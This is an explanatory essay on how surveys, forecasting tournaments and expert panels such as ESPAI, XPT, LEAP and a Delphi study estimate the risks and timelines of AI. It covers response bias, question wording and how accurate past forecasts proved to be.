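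Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to take part in ESPAI because she doesn't usually answer strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspects that the survey attracts junior people and people keen to be heard. She also criticised the organisers for leaving out the main AI ethics conferences, whose authors might have different priorities.

Other critics object that Open Philanthropy helped pay for the survey, because it has ties to the effective altruism movement, where many regard AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Grace replies that she has little reason to please anybody because funding for such work has been easy to find, and that much of the money goes to respondents to reduce bias. A funder's opinions are a reason to inspect a survey closely, but judging whether its answers are too high or too low requires looking at who responded.

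Grace, who runs the rival survey, has criticised the London survey on the same ground. AI Impacts lists its 4% response rate, the lack of any reported effort to reduce or measure non-response bias, an unclear method of choosing whom to invite, and the exclusion of a fifth of the completed surveys (the London team received 5,318 and used 4,260). In their 2026 paper, O'Donovan and colleagues answer some of her points. They describe the archive categories and the random selection, and explain that they kept only completed surveys from people who had ticked a consent box. They do not compare people who responded with people who didn't, and they concede that "some self-selection bias" is likely.

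### How wrong could the figures be?

One can work out the largest error that non-response could possibly cause. Let *r* be the share of invited people who respond, *p* the share of respondents who hold some view, and *q* the share of non-respondents who hold it. The share among everyone invited is then

*rp* + (1 − *r*)*q*.

In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), 15% of the researchers invited responded, and 38% of those respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Without further assumptions about the non-respondents, the share of all invited researchers who hold this view could be anywhere from about 6%, if no non-respondents hold it (0.15 × 0.38), to about 91%, if all of them do (0.15 × 0.38 + 0.85).

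The same calculation gives an even wider range for the London survey. In that survey, 87% of respondents said AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, but the results include 4.3% of the researchers invited, so the share of all invited researchers who think so could be anywhere from about 4% to 99%.

A survey can be accurate even when its bounds are this wide. Pew's polls, which have a cumulative response rate of 3%, would have bounds at least as wide. The formula is more useful in reverse, to calculate how much non-respondents would have to differ from respondents to produce a given result. For the true share in ESPAI to be 20% rather than 38%, about 17% of non-respondents would have to hold the view, less than half the rate among respondents. For it to be 10%, only about 5% of non-respondents could hold it.

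Grace suggests paying some people much more than $50 and seeing whether their answers differ. Suppose she drew 500 researchers at random and paid them enough to get answers from 80%, and 30% of those who answered gave at least a 10% risk. The share of all researchers who would give that answer would then be between 24% and 44%, give or take a few points for chance. This survey would narrow the range more than another 10,000 answers collected at a 15% response rate.

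### What narrows the range

Until somebody does that, the evidence is indirect. Grace and colleagues report that 95% of ESPAI respondents finished the survey, and that on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Even if the 5% who didn't finish were the least worried people in the sample, the true median would be the answer now at the 47.5th percentile, which is 5%, the same as the reported median.

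Another 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything, as someone with Dietterich's objections might. If all of them would have put the risk below 5%, the share giving at least 10% would fall from 38% to about 32%, and the share giving at least 5% from 58% to about 49%. The median would fall just below 5%. This assumption is deliberately harsh. Many of the 492 probably left because they were busy, and they could see only the first three pages without answering a question, of which only the third mentions extinction.

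The great majority of the people invited never opened the survey. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on random samples of 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited, which supports Mitchell's guess about junior people.

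These differences matter only if the underrepresented groups hold different opinions, and mostly they don't seem to. Respondents in industry and academia gave the same median probability of extinction or a similar outcome, 5%. Among highly cited researchers, 59% saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, compared with 58% of all respondents. The share was 48% among those who had spent twenty years or more in their field, so the longest-serving researchers may be slightly less worried. People who had studied in Asia had a median of 10%, and researchers in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond, so the overall figure might have been higher if more of them had.

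But this comparison, like the weighting of polls, can't account for differences that nobody measured. Of two professors with the same record, one may have replied because she was alarmed and the other declined because he thought the survey was alarmist.

A better test for that kind of bias is how interested the respondents were in the subject. If worried people had been much more likely to respond, many respondents should have thought hard about it beforehand, but only 10.3% said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Even if all of these respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome and were removed, about 53% of the rest would still have given at least 5%, so the median would stay at 5% or more.

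AI Impacts adds that respondents who had thought about the matter little or very little, at most in a few conversations, also had a median of 5% on the extinction questions, while those who had thought about it a lot had a median of 9%. So the headline figure doesn't come from a small group of especially worried researchers. This is weaker evidence about the people who didn't respond, since it assumes that they resemble the respondents with little interest. Respondents who had thought less about the subject are also less likely to have biased the sample through their interest in it, but their 5% deserves less weight as an expert judgement, so Dietterich's criticism still holds on that point.

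Some people do refuse to respond because of their opinions. In 2024 Grace asked non-respondents for their reasons, and two of the twelve who replied mentioned wanting to prevent the consequences they expected from such research. A small informal poll suggested that such people might make up about 10% of non-respondents, which she thinks is too high. Even at 10%, if all of them put the risk below 10% and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the 38% would fall only to about 35%.

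The sample could also be biased in the opposite direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys of this kind may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. People who think AI is dangerous may avoid careers in it, and ESPAI would miss them even if everyone invited replied.

The audience at a public Harvard University event about existential risk from AI gives an idea of how unchecked self-selection can affect a survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before the event began, the audience's median answer to a question adapted from ESPAI's was in the range from 40% to 60%, compared with ESPAI's median of 5%. Self-selection can't account for the whole gap, because the audience weren't mostly the kind of people ESPAI surveyed, the wording differed slightly, and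 more than two years of AI progress separated the surveys. Still, ESPAI's median would probably have been far higher if its respondents had mainly been people so absorbed by the subject.

Surveys by teams other than AI Impacts have also found worried researchers. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed authors from two of the same conferences and received 524 replies to 2,652 invitations (20%). The median respondent gave a 2% chance of an extremely bad outcome. In 2022, Michael and colleagues asked 327 researchers who work on computers and language whether AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, and 36% agreed. Because Zhang's median of 2% differs from AI Impacts' 5% among such similar people, the exact median deserves much less confidence than the finding that a substantial minority of AI researchers take the risk seriously.

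## What forecasting panels and multi-round expert studies find

A survey like ESPAI records what a researcher thinks on one day. Her answer doesn't show why she chose 5% and not 20%, or whether she would say the same a year later. Some of the questions, such as how good or bad the long-run outcome will be, also have no agreed test of who was right. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues argue in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) for surveying the same people regularly, asking for their reasons, and using questions that later events will settle.

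Such questions need strict rules. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to make forecasts more accurate, asked experts when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but the order didn't count because Anthropic had already released both models. Strict rules can exclude events people care about, but they leave little room for argument afterwards about what the question meant.

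Once a question has a definite answer, researchers can reward accuracy in a way that also rewards honesty. A common method is the Brier score, which gives a forecast of probability *p* a score of (*p* − *o*)², where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance is 10%. If she reports 10%, her expected score is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. If she says 30% to raise the alarm, it is 0.1 × 0.7² + 0.9 × 0.3² = 0.13, and if she says 0%, it is 0.10. She does best on average by reporting what she believes. The $50 payment that ESPAI offered, by contrast, did not depend on people's answers.

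### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and superforecasters, people whose forecasts in past tournaments were unusually accurate. The recruitment call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked applicants to fill in a form about their views on existential risk, so they knew the subject before they signed up, unlike most people who opened ESPAI's invitation.

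Hadshar, in a post written with the institute, describes a four-stage process. Participants first made forecasts alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams. Finally, they read another team's arguments and could revise their forecasts again.

Because a correct forecast of human extinction can't be rewarded afterward, the institute paid bonuses for explanations that persuaded others and for accurate predictions of what other participants would forecast. It wanted to find out whether skill at predicting others' forecasts is an early sign of reliable long-range forecasting. The participants with the most skill at this gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This is weak evidence that the lower figures are right, because someone with typical opinions can predict other people's answers fairly well by assuming they match her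 own.

The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the AI experts' median was about 3%, roughly eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. In percentage points, the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. But people who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for nuclear weapons and biological threats, so some of the disagreement probably comes from differing general views of how often unprecedented disasters happen.

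*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither side had changed the other's views much, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

Few people changed their minds, and participants who commented on the announcement blamed the format. The study's debates took place in written comment threads, and one participant remembered often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another wondered whether team loyalty had made people stubborn. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. These conditions could explain why few people changed their minds, but not why the groups started so far apart. Selection may partly explain that initial gap, since about 42% of the experts had attended an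 effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

### How LEAP works

In June 2025 the institute started a longer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute asks the panel five or six questions about once a month and plans to continue for at least three years. In the first three rounds, 339 experts completed at least one survey: 76 computer scientists, 76 people working in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and a sample of the public answer the same questions.

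Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, and there are prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster 90, compared with about 16 minutes for ESPAI. Fatigue is a risk in such panels, and the number of experts answering fell by 23% between the first and second waves, but by only 4% between the second and third.

Murphy and colleagues wanted to recruit people a policymaker would be likely to consult, so they listed often-cited scientists, prominent economists, staff at leading AI companies and researchers at policy institutes. Participants could also recommend colleagues. The lists eventually held about 4,000 names, and 280 of those people (about 7%) took part, so non-response is as much of a worry here as it was for ESPAI.

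Unlike ESPAI's organisers, Murphy and colleagues compared respondents with non-respondents on a trait closely related to opinions about AI risk. Among the experts who responded, 28% had ties to effective altruism, against 14% of those invited. This broad definition included anyone whose work focuses on AI safety. Giving these respondents less weight made no meaningful difference to results on matters such as AI's progress and its use at work. Forecasts of catastrophe could be more sensitive to the weighting, because effective altruists' views are most distinctive on that subject.

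On many questions, participants give a range as well as a best guess, which makes it possible to separate two things that a one-number survey mixes up. The total variance of a group's forecasts (a measure of how spread out they are) is

average variance within each person's forecast + variance between people's central forecasts.

Across LEAP's early questions, Murphy and colleagues found that 51% of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and 49% from uncertainty within each expert's own forecast. Much of the uncertainty would therefore remain even if every expert agreed on the best guess. A similar split would arise if one expert expected AI to assist with 10% of working hours and another expected 30%, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. The variance within each forecast would be 10² = 100. The two central forecasts would each lie 10 points from their average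 of 20%, so the variance between them would also be 100, half of the total.

Panel members also explain each forecast in writing. Over three waves, the experts, superforecasters and public wrote 1.7 million words, which Murphy and colleagues searched for the mechanisms behind fast and slow forecasts. People and language models judge the explanations together, and the best ones win prizes. The criteria are secret so that nobody can write to please the judges. The explanations can show that two people answered 5% for quite different reasons, though a fluent explanation may not give the reasoning that led someone to the number.

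### A catastrophe if progress is slow, and if it is rapid

In Wave 9, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked for the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity (over 800 million people today) within five years. The forecasts were conditional, meaning that each assumed a stated scenario. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

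| Median expert's probability of an AI-related catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by five for 2050 and 2100 and by more than twelve for 2030, though the 2030 risk starts from only about one in 1,250.

A single unconditional figure would not show where people disagree. Two experts could both accept the table's figures for 2100 and still give different overall probabilities of catastrophe. Suppose, for simplicity, that they consider only these two scenarios. An expert who gives rapid progress a 20% chance arrives at 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%, while one who gives it an 80% chance arrives at 8.4%. Their totals differ only because they disagree about how fast AI will improve, and they will find out who was right about that by 2030.

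The difference between the rows doesn't isolate the risk that speed adds, because a world with rapid progress probably also has more intense competition between companies and weaker regulation, and forecasters may have taken those into account. The institute says only that the scenarios partially identify the extra risk. Conditional forecasts are also hard to check, because at most one of the scenarios will happen and the forecasts for the other can never be scored.

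People with high and low forecasts agreed in their written reasons that fast progress is riskier because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and governments to respond with protective rules.

The panel also estimated the risk of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause. If progress is rapid, the median expert puts that risk at 15% by 2100 and attributes about two-thirds of it to AI. If progress is slow, AI's share is roughly 30%. Some who gave a high share argued that AI is becoming so involved in other dangers that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. An engineered pandemic, for example, might involve a chatbot at some stage. AI's share therefore depends partly on how much it has to contribute before people call a catastrophe AI-related.

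The institute also asked about an event much smaller than extinction, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave it a median probability of 70%, and experts gave it 62%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. So a person can think a serious AI disaster is likely and still put the chance of extinction well under 1%.

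### What changed between 2025 and 2026

Unlike a one-off survey, LEAP can also follow individuals over time. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported on Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May and repeated a question from the previous summer. Panel members placed AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

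Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most individuals changed little, but about 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one.

The gap between the two groups shrank from 0.36 to 0.17 of a level in nine months. The tournament's four months of debate had not narrowed disagreement about extinction by a comparable amount. AI advanced a lot in those nine months, and superforecasters may respond more to events than to other people's arguments. The comparison can't show this, though, because agreeing that AI will matter as much as electricity is much easier than agreeing on whether it will kill everyone.

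The institute also asked about artificial general intelligence. It defined this as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median forecast for when is 2050.

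The experts' 50% date of 2050 applies only to the 80% of cases in which the system arrives this century, so the overall chance of its arriving by 2050 is about 40% (0.8 × 50%). The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (50/80), which would be in the late 2050s, between the experts' 50% date and their 75% date of 2065. These figures are approximate because they treat the medians as if they were one person's answers.

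### The Delphi study of 272 experts

LEAP's questions are mostly about AI as a whole. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in 37 countries to compare 24 separate risks, from discrimination to cyberattacks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing a summary of the group's answers from each round. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025.

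For each risk they knew about, the experts divided a 100% probability among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm included outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as democracy. The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new safeguards against AI's risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

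Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. With mitigations, only five were above 10%, but none fell below 5%. The five risks with the highest average severity were:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% interval | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
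| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competition that leads developers to release unsafe systems | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

Experts thus rated the race to release AI systems as a major danger in itself. They also seem to consider it unusually fixable, since their figure for it fell by more than half with mitigations, compared with a little under half for dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues warn that absolute reductions are hard to compare because risks with higher figures had further to fall. Proportional reductions are less affected by this. Still, each expert could have imagined different policies, because the description of the mitigations was deliberately brief.

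These probabilities are far above LEAP's for 2030, but a $100 billion loss is enough to count as a catastrophe here, whereas LEAP's threshold is more than 800 million deaths. These probabilities are also means rather than medians. The number 18 is fairly uncertain. For false information, the interval runs from below 10% to well above it, and Saeri and colleagues note that a slightly different definition of catastrophe could move some risks above or below 10%.

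The estimates also can't be combined into one overall probability, because the risks aren't independent and some overlap. If someone used AI to make a biological weapon, that event could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. Without independence, the study's figures only show that the chance is no lower than that of the most likely risk, about 21%.

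### Who joined the Delphi panel

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a panel that included professors, government policymakers, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, and people who manage AI risk at banks and other large companies. The researchers invited 826 people from their own database and through participants' recommendations, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. The other 109 experts came through a public self-nomination form and professional networks, so nobody knows how many others saw those appeals and didn't respond.

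Saeri and colleagues defined expertise as knowledge of "identifying, assessing, or addressing harms" from AI, and required at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. This definition suits a study that ranks harms, but it excludes most of the researchers who build AI systems and rarely study their dangers. People who think a risk is imaginary are also less likely to qualify, because they are unlikely to spend two years working on it.

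Experts rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise, which added a second layer of selection. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. Someone who rated biological weapons, for example, probably chose to study them because they worried her. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and also that domain experts often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. The study is therefore better evidence about which AI risks specialists consider most serious than about how probable a catastrophe is.

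### What repeated rounds do to disagreement

Experts sometimes disagree only because they understand a term differently. If one thinks "false information" means chatbot errors and another thinks it includes deliberate propaganda, they will disagree until one of them reads the other's explanation. A second round can remove this kind of disagreement. It shouldn't remove disagreement that comes from different evidence or values, but it may if people move towards the average just to fit in. The Delphi experts answered anonymously, which reduces the pressure to agree with famous colleagues, but they could still see what most of the group thought.

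After three rounds, the panel largely agreed on who is most exposed to the risks (users and the public) and who is most responsible for addressing them (developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies). Agreement was strongest on extreme ratings. The experts reached consensus on 81% of the cases with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". The definition of consensus doesn't explain this gap, because it was looser for medians in the middle of the scale. Consensus required 90% of ratings to be within one step of the median, which allows three of the five ratings when the median is in the middle but only two when it is at the end.

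The panel's experts mostly agreed that each risk would do substantial harm, but they remained sharply divided over how likely the worst level of harm, catastrophe, was. When each expert named three top concerns, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 27% of lists.

Two features of the procedure could also have affected how much the answers changed. Later rounds showed people their earlier ratings already filled in, so keeping them took the least effort. And 58 of the 272 experts didn't complete all three rounds, which can make a group appear to converge even if nobody changes their mind. For example, if eight of ten experts put a risk at 10% and two put it at 60%, the average is 20%. If the two who said 60% quit, the average falls to 10% and the remaining experts all agree.

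### How the forecasts have scored

By September 2025, events had settled 38 of the XPT's 172 questions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong...* (2025), the institute's review of those questions, found that participants had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, an AI system performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts had given this an 8.6% chance, and superforecasters 2.3%. Across this result and the results of three language model tests, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%.

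Across the 38 questions, however, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the true figure was $7.50. One explanation is that experts tend to be biased toward expecting fast progress in their own field, which can look like skill when progress is fast. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, which is a reason to report medians from panels like LEAP.

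Forecasters went on underestimating AI after the tournament. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who is himself on the LEAP panel, concluded that superforecasters and the public had been furthest too low, while AI experts had done better but were still too low. Heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. These are some of the forecasts that he and others have checked:

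| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics (LEAP experts) | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI (most forecasters) | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics (AI researchers, December 2024) | about 2054 | September 2026, by Todd's account |
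| FrontierMath (an earlier forecasting survey) | 40% by the end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| Cybench, a test of computer hacking (the same survey) | 62% by the end of 2025 | 82% |

The last two rows come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which is less critical of the forecasts than Todd is. The median forecasts for 2025 were close to the actual results on most tests, except Cybench. But the same forecasters predicted only about half as much revenue as the AI companies earned, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. Forecasts a year ahead seem to have been much more accurate than forecasts several years ahead, as one would expect when progress accelerates and people extend the old trend.

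Todd chose which forecasts to review, and he admits that his own were also mostly too low. He notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect yet on employment or economic output. So forecasters have been better at predicting AI's wider economic effects than its abilities, and a catastrophe forecast depends on both. If AI keeps exceeding expectations, the rapid row of LEAP's table becomes more relevant than the slow one. That would raise the overall risk, but it wouldn't show that the 10% in the rapid row is too low.

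### Why a good record says little about 2100

In the XPT, forecasters who were more accurate on the 38 settled questions were not noticeably more or less worried about long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero. The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run forecasts to trust, but these results give no basis for doing so. A real relationship could have gone undetected, because several of the questions measured the progress of language models, so the set amounts to fewer than 38 separate tests.

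The Brier score shows part of the difficulty. Suppose one person gives AI-caused extinction by 2100 a 3% chance and another gives it 0.38%. Their forecasts can be scored only if it doesn't happen, and the scores would then be 0.0009 and 0.00001. That difference is about a hundredth of the difference between the scores for 50% and 60% forecasts of an ordinary event that does happen (0.25 and 0.16).

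Survival is also weak evidence about who was right. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 1% chance expects to avoid it 99% of the time, and someone who says 5% expects to avoid it 95% of the time. Avoiding it therefore favours the first person by only 0.99/0.95, or 1.04 to 1. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 in her favour would require about 73 independent catastrophes of this kind not to happen, and the twenty-first century can be observed only once. Forecasters could practise on large sets of unlikely but ordinary events, which would at least test whether events they give a 1% chance happen about 1% of the time. Many people may need the practice, since in a wording experiment run alongside the XPT, the public's estimates of extinction risk were far lower when they answered in odds instead of percentages.

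Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions whose answers were known within two years. These questions usually concern familiar things such as elections, where past cases are a guide. There are no past cases of machines that outthink people, and better forecasters won't solve this problem by themselves. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasting systems now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but says researchers still have to learn how quickly that success fades on other kinds, such as conditional ones.

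In the XPT, the participants most and least concerned about AI mostly expected the same things to happen soon. One commenter quotes the institute's report as finding "surprisingly high levels of agreement" between the two groups on 45 shorter-run indicators. Short-run results are therefore less help in judging which group is right, because when both make the same prediction for 2025, the result can't favour either.

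The groups do disagree on one question due in 2030, which is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 (0.99/0.91). Even a yes would mainly be evidence about how soon such systems arrive, and much weaker evidence about whether they will kill anyone.

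## How the form of a question changes experts' answers

Nobody can check a probability of extinction against events, as they can check a forecast of an AI company's revenue for next year against its accounts, so it is hard to tell whether the wording of a question pushed the answers up or down. Researchers can look for such effects by splitting a sample and asking each group the question in a different way. They have found no difference in the median answer between some versions of a question about extinction, and a 750,000-fold difference between others.

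### Percentages or "1 in X"

The factor of 750,000 comes from a survey of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute reported with the XPT. Some respondents gave the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, as a percentage. Their median answer was 5%, or 1 in 20. Others first read examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their answer as "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million.

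These respondents were neither AI experts nor superforecasters. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, an employee writing in a personal capacity compared superforecasters with "educated members of the public" and said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect on the tournament's own participants, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Another commenter pointed out that even a smaller effect could be enormous. If the other format lowered the AI experts' 3% by a factor of only 1,000, their estimate for AI-caused extinction would be about 1 in 33,000.

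The experiment changed both the format and the examples. People mostly see percentages in elections and weather forecasts, where the chances are seldom tiny, and "1 in X" in lotteries, so the format alone might suggest what a small chance looks like. Alternatively, the lightning example may have acted as an anchor, a number people stay close to because they have just seen it. To separate the two effects, researchers would need four groups, so that each format is paired once with rare events and once with common ones, such as rolling a five on a die (1 in 6).

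ESPAI's respondents answered in percentages, and their median was also 5%. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Katja Grace gives several reasons for doubting that they really meant something far smaller. A researcher whose true guess was one in a million, but who felt obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents gave 10% or 50%, and it would be odd if they too meant something minuscule. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave answers similar to or somewhat higher than the others' answers, which is evidence against the idea that reflection leads people to much lower figures. Grace also knows of only one experiment that has found the effect, and says that even if others replicated it, the lower answers wouldn't necessarily be more reliable.

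The public in the experiment did arrive at 5%, which weakens Grace's argument about whole numbers. They probably had no number in mind and chose one that felt small on the scale in front of them, rather than rounding up from one in 15 million. A researcher who has barely considered extinction could do the same. Answers from people who have thought about it more are better evidence, though some of them may have done so because they were already worried. Grace accepts that many of the 0% and 1% answers may stand for tiny fractions of a percent, but correcting those wouldn't move the median.

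Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in an interview that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). Comparisons between groups that answered on the same scale are more reliable, provided the scale affects both groups about equally. AI Impacts could test its own 5% figure by giving a random half of the respondents in its next survey the "1 in X" version.

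### Three descriptions of extinction

ESPAI already varies its description of the event. Each respondent received one of three questions at random:

| What AI might cause | Median answer, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| The same, but through human inability to control advanced AI systems | 10% |
| The same as the first, but within the next 100 years | 5% |

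Logically, the first description should get the highest answer, because it covers everything the second does and more. If a terrorist used AI to design a virus that killed everyone, for example, that would count only under the first, since nobody had lost control of the AI. Yet the median for the second, narrower event was twice as high. Nobody answered both questions, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but the groups were random and should have had much the same opinions. Perhaps naming a mechanism makes the event easier to imagine.

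However, the jump in the median from 5% to 10% exaggerates the difference in answers. People favour round numbers, so few answers fall between 5% and 10%, and the median moves from one to the other as soon as half the respondents say at least 10%. Grace and colleagues report that this share ranged from 38% to 51% across their questions about outcomes as bad as extinction. The 51% must belong to the loss-of-control version, because only that version had a median of 10%.

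The 38% comes from the separate question that asked respondents to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes. That question is worded differently and assumes that high-level machine intelligence exists, but its layout may matter too. Having to assign a percentage to each of four less terrible outcomes reminds respondents how else things could go, which a question only about extinction doesn't do. The 13-point difference between the answers to the two questions is too large to be chance, since the margins of error are at most about 4 points.

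Adding a deadline of 100 years made no difference to the median. Respondents may expect any such disaster to come within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the date. AI Impacts cautiously concludes that if the typical researcher gives at least 5% to the event within 100 years, she should give at least 5% to its ever happening. But the questions don't separate extinction from disempowerment, so the answers don't show how much of that 5% is for extinction. Grace lists this among the survey's limitations, and says that some respondents mentioned dangers other than extinction in written comments. A headline such as "AI researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction" leaves out disempowerment, which may be most of what some of them had in mind.

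### Every task, or every job

ESPAI's dates show a much larger inconsistency. The survey asks some researchers when high-level machine intelligence, which covers every *task*, will be feasible. It asks others about the full automation of labour, when machines could be built to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions concern feasibility rather than adoption, and both exclude work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

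In 2023, experts' combined forecast reached a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047, but didn't reach 50% for every job until 2116, even though jobs consist of tasks and a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues found a gap of more than sixty years in all three rounds they report, including one of 104 years in 2022.

The researchers say they don't know why the jobs question drew later dates than the tasks question. The jobs question followed several others about automating particular occupations, including surgeon and AI researcher, and respondents also had to name an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Anyone who had just pictured the hardest job to automate would probably give a late date. Also, only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents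 may also think that a job involves more than its tasks, such as deciding which ones need doing. To test the effect of the preceding questions, AI Impacts could ask a random half of the tasks group to name the hardest task to automate before giving a date.

The dates also depend on whether researchers give a year or a probability. Half of the respondents said how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within stated numbers of years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 data published by AI Impacts, lists the median answers before any curve-fitting:

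| Event | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within a stated time |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task | 20 years | 30% within 20 years, 50% within 40 years |
| Machines can do every job | 70 years | 10% within 50 years |

For tasks, the typical researcher asked for a date saw an even chance within 20 years, while the typical researcher asked for a probability saw an even chance within 40. A journalist could use this one survey to report either that AI experts see an even chance of machines matching all human work within 20 years or that they see only a one-in-ten chance within 50.

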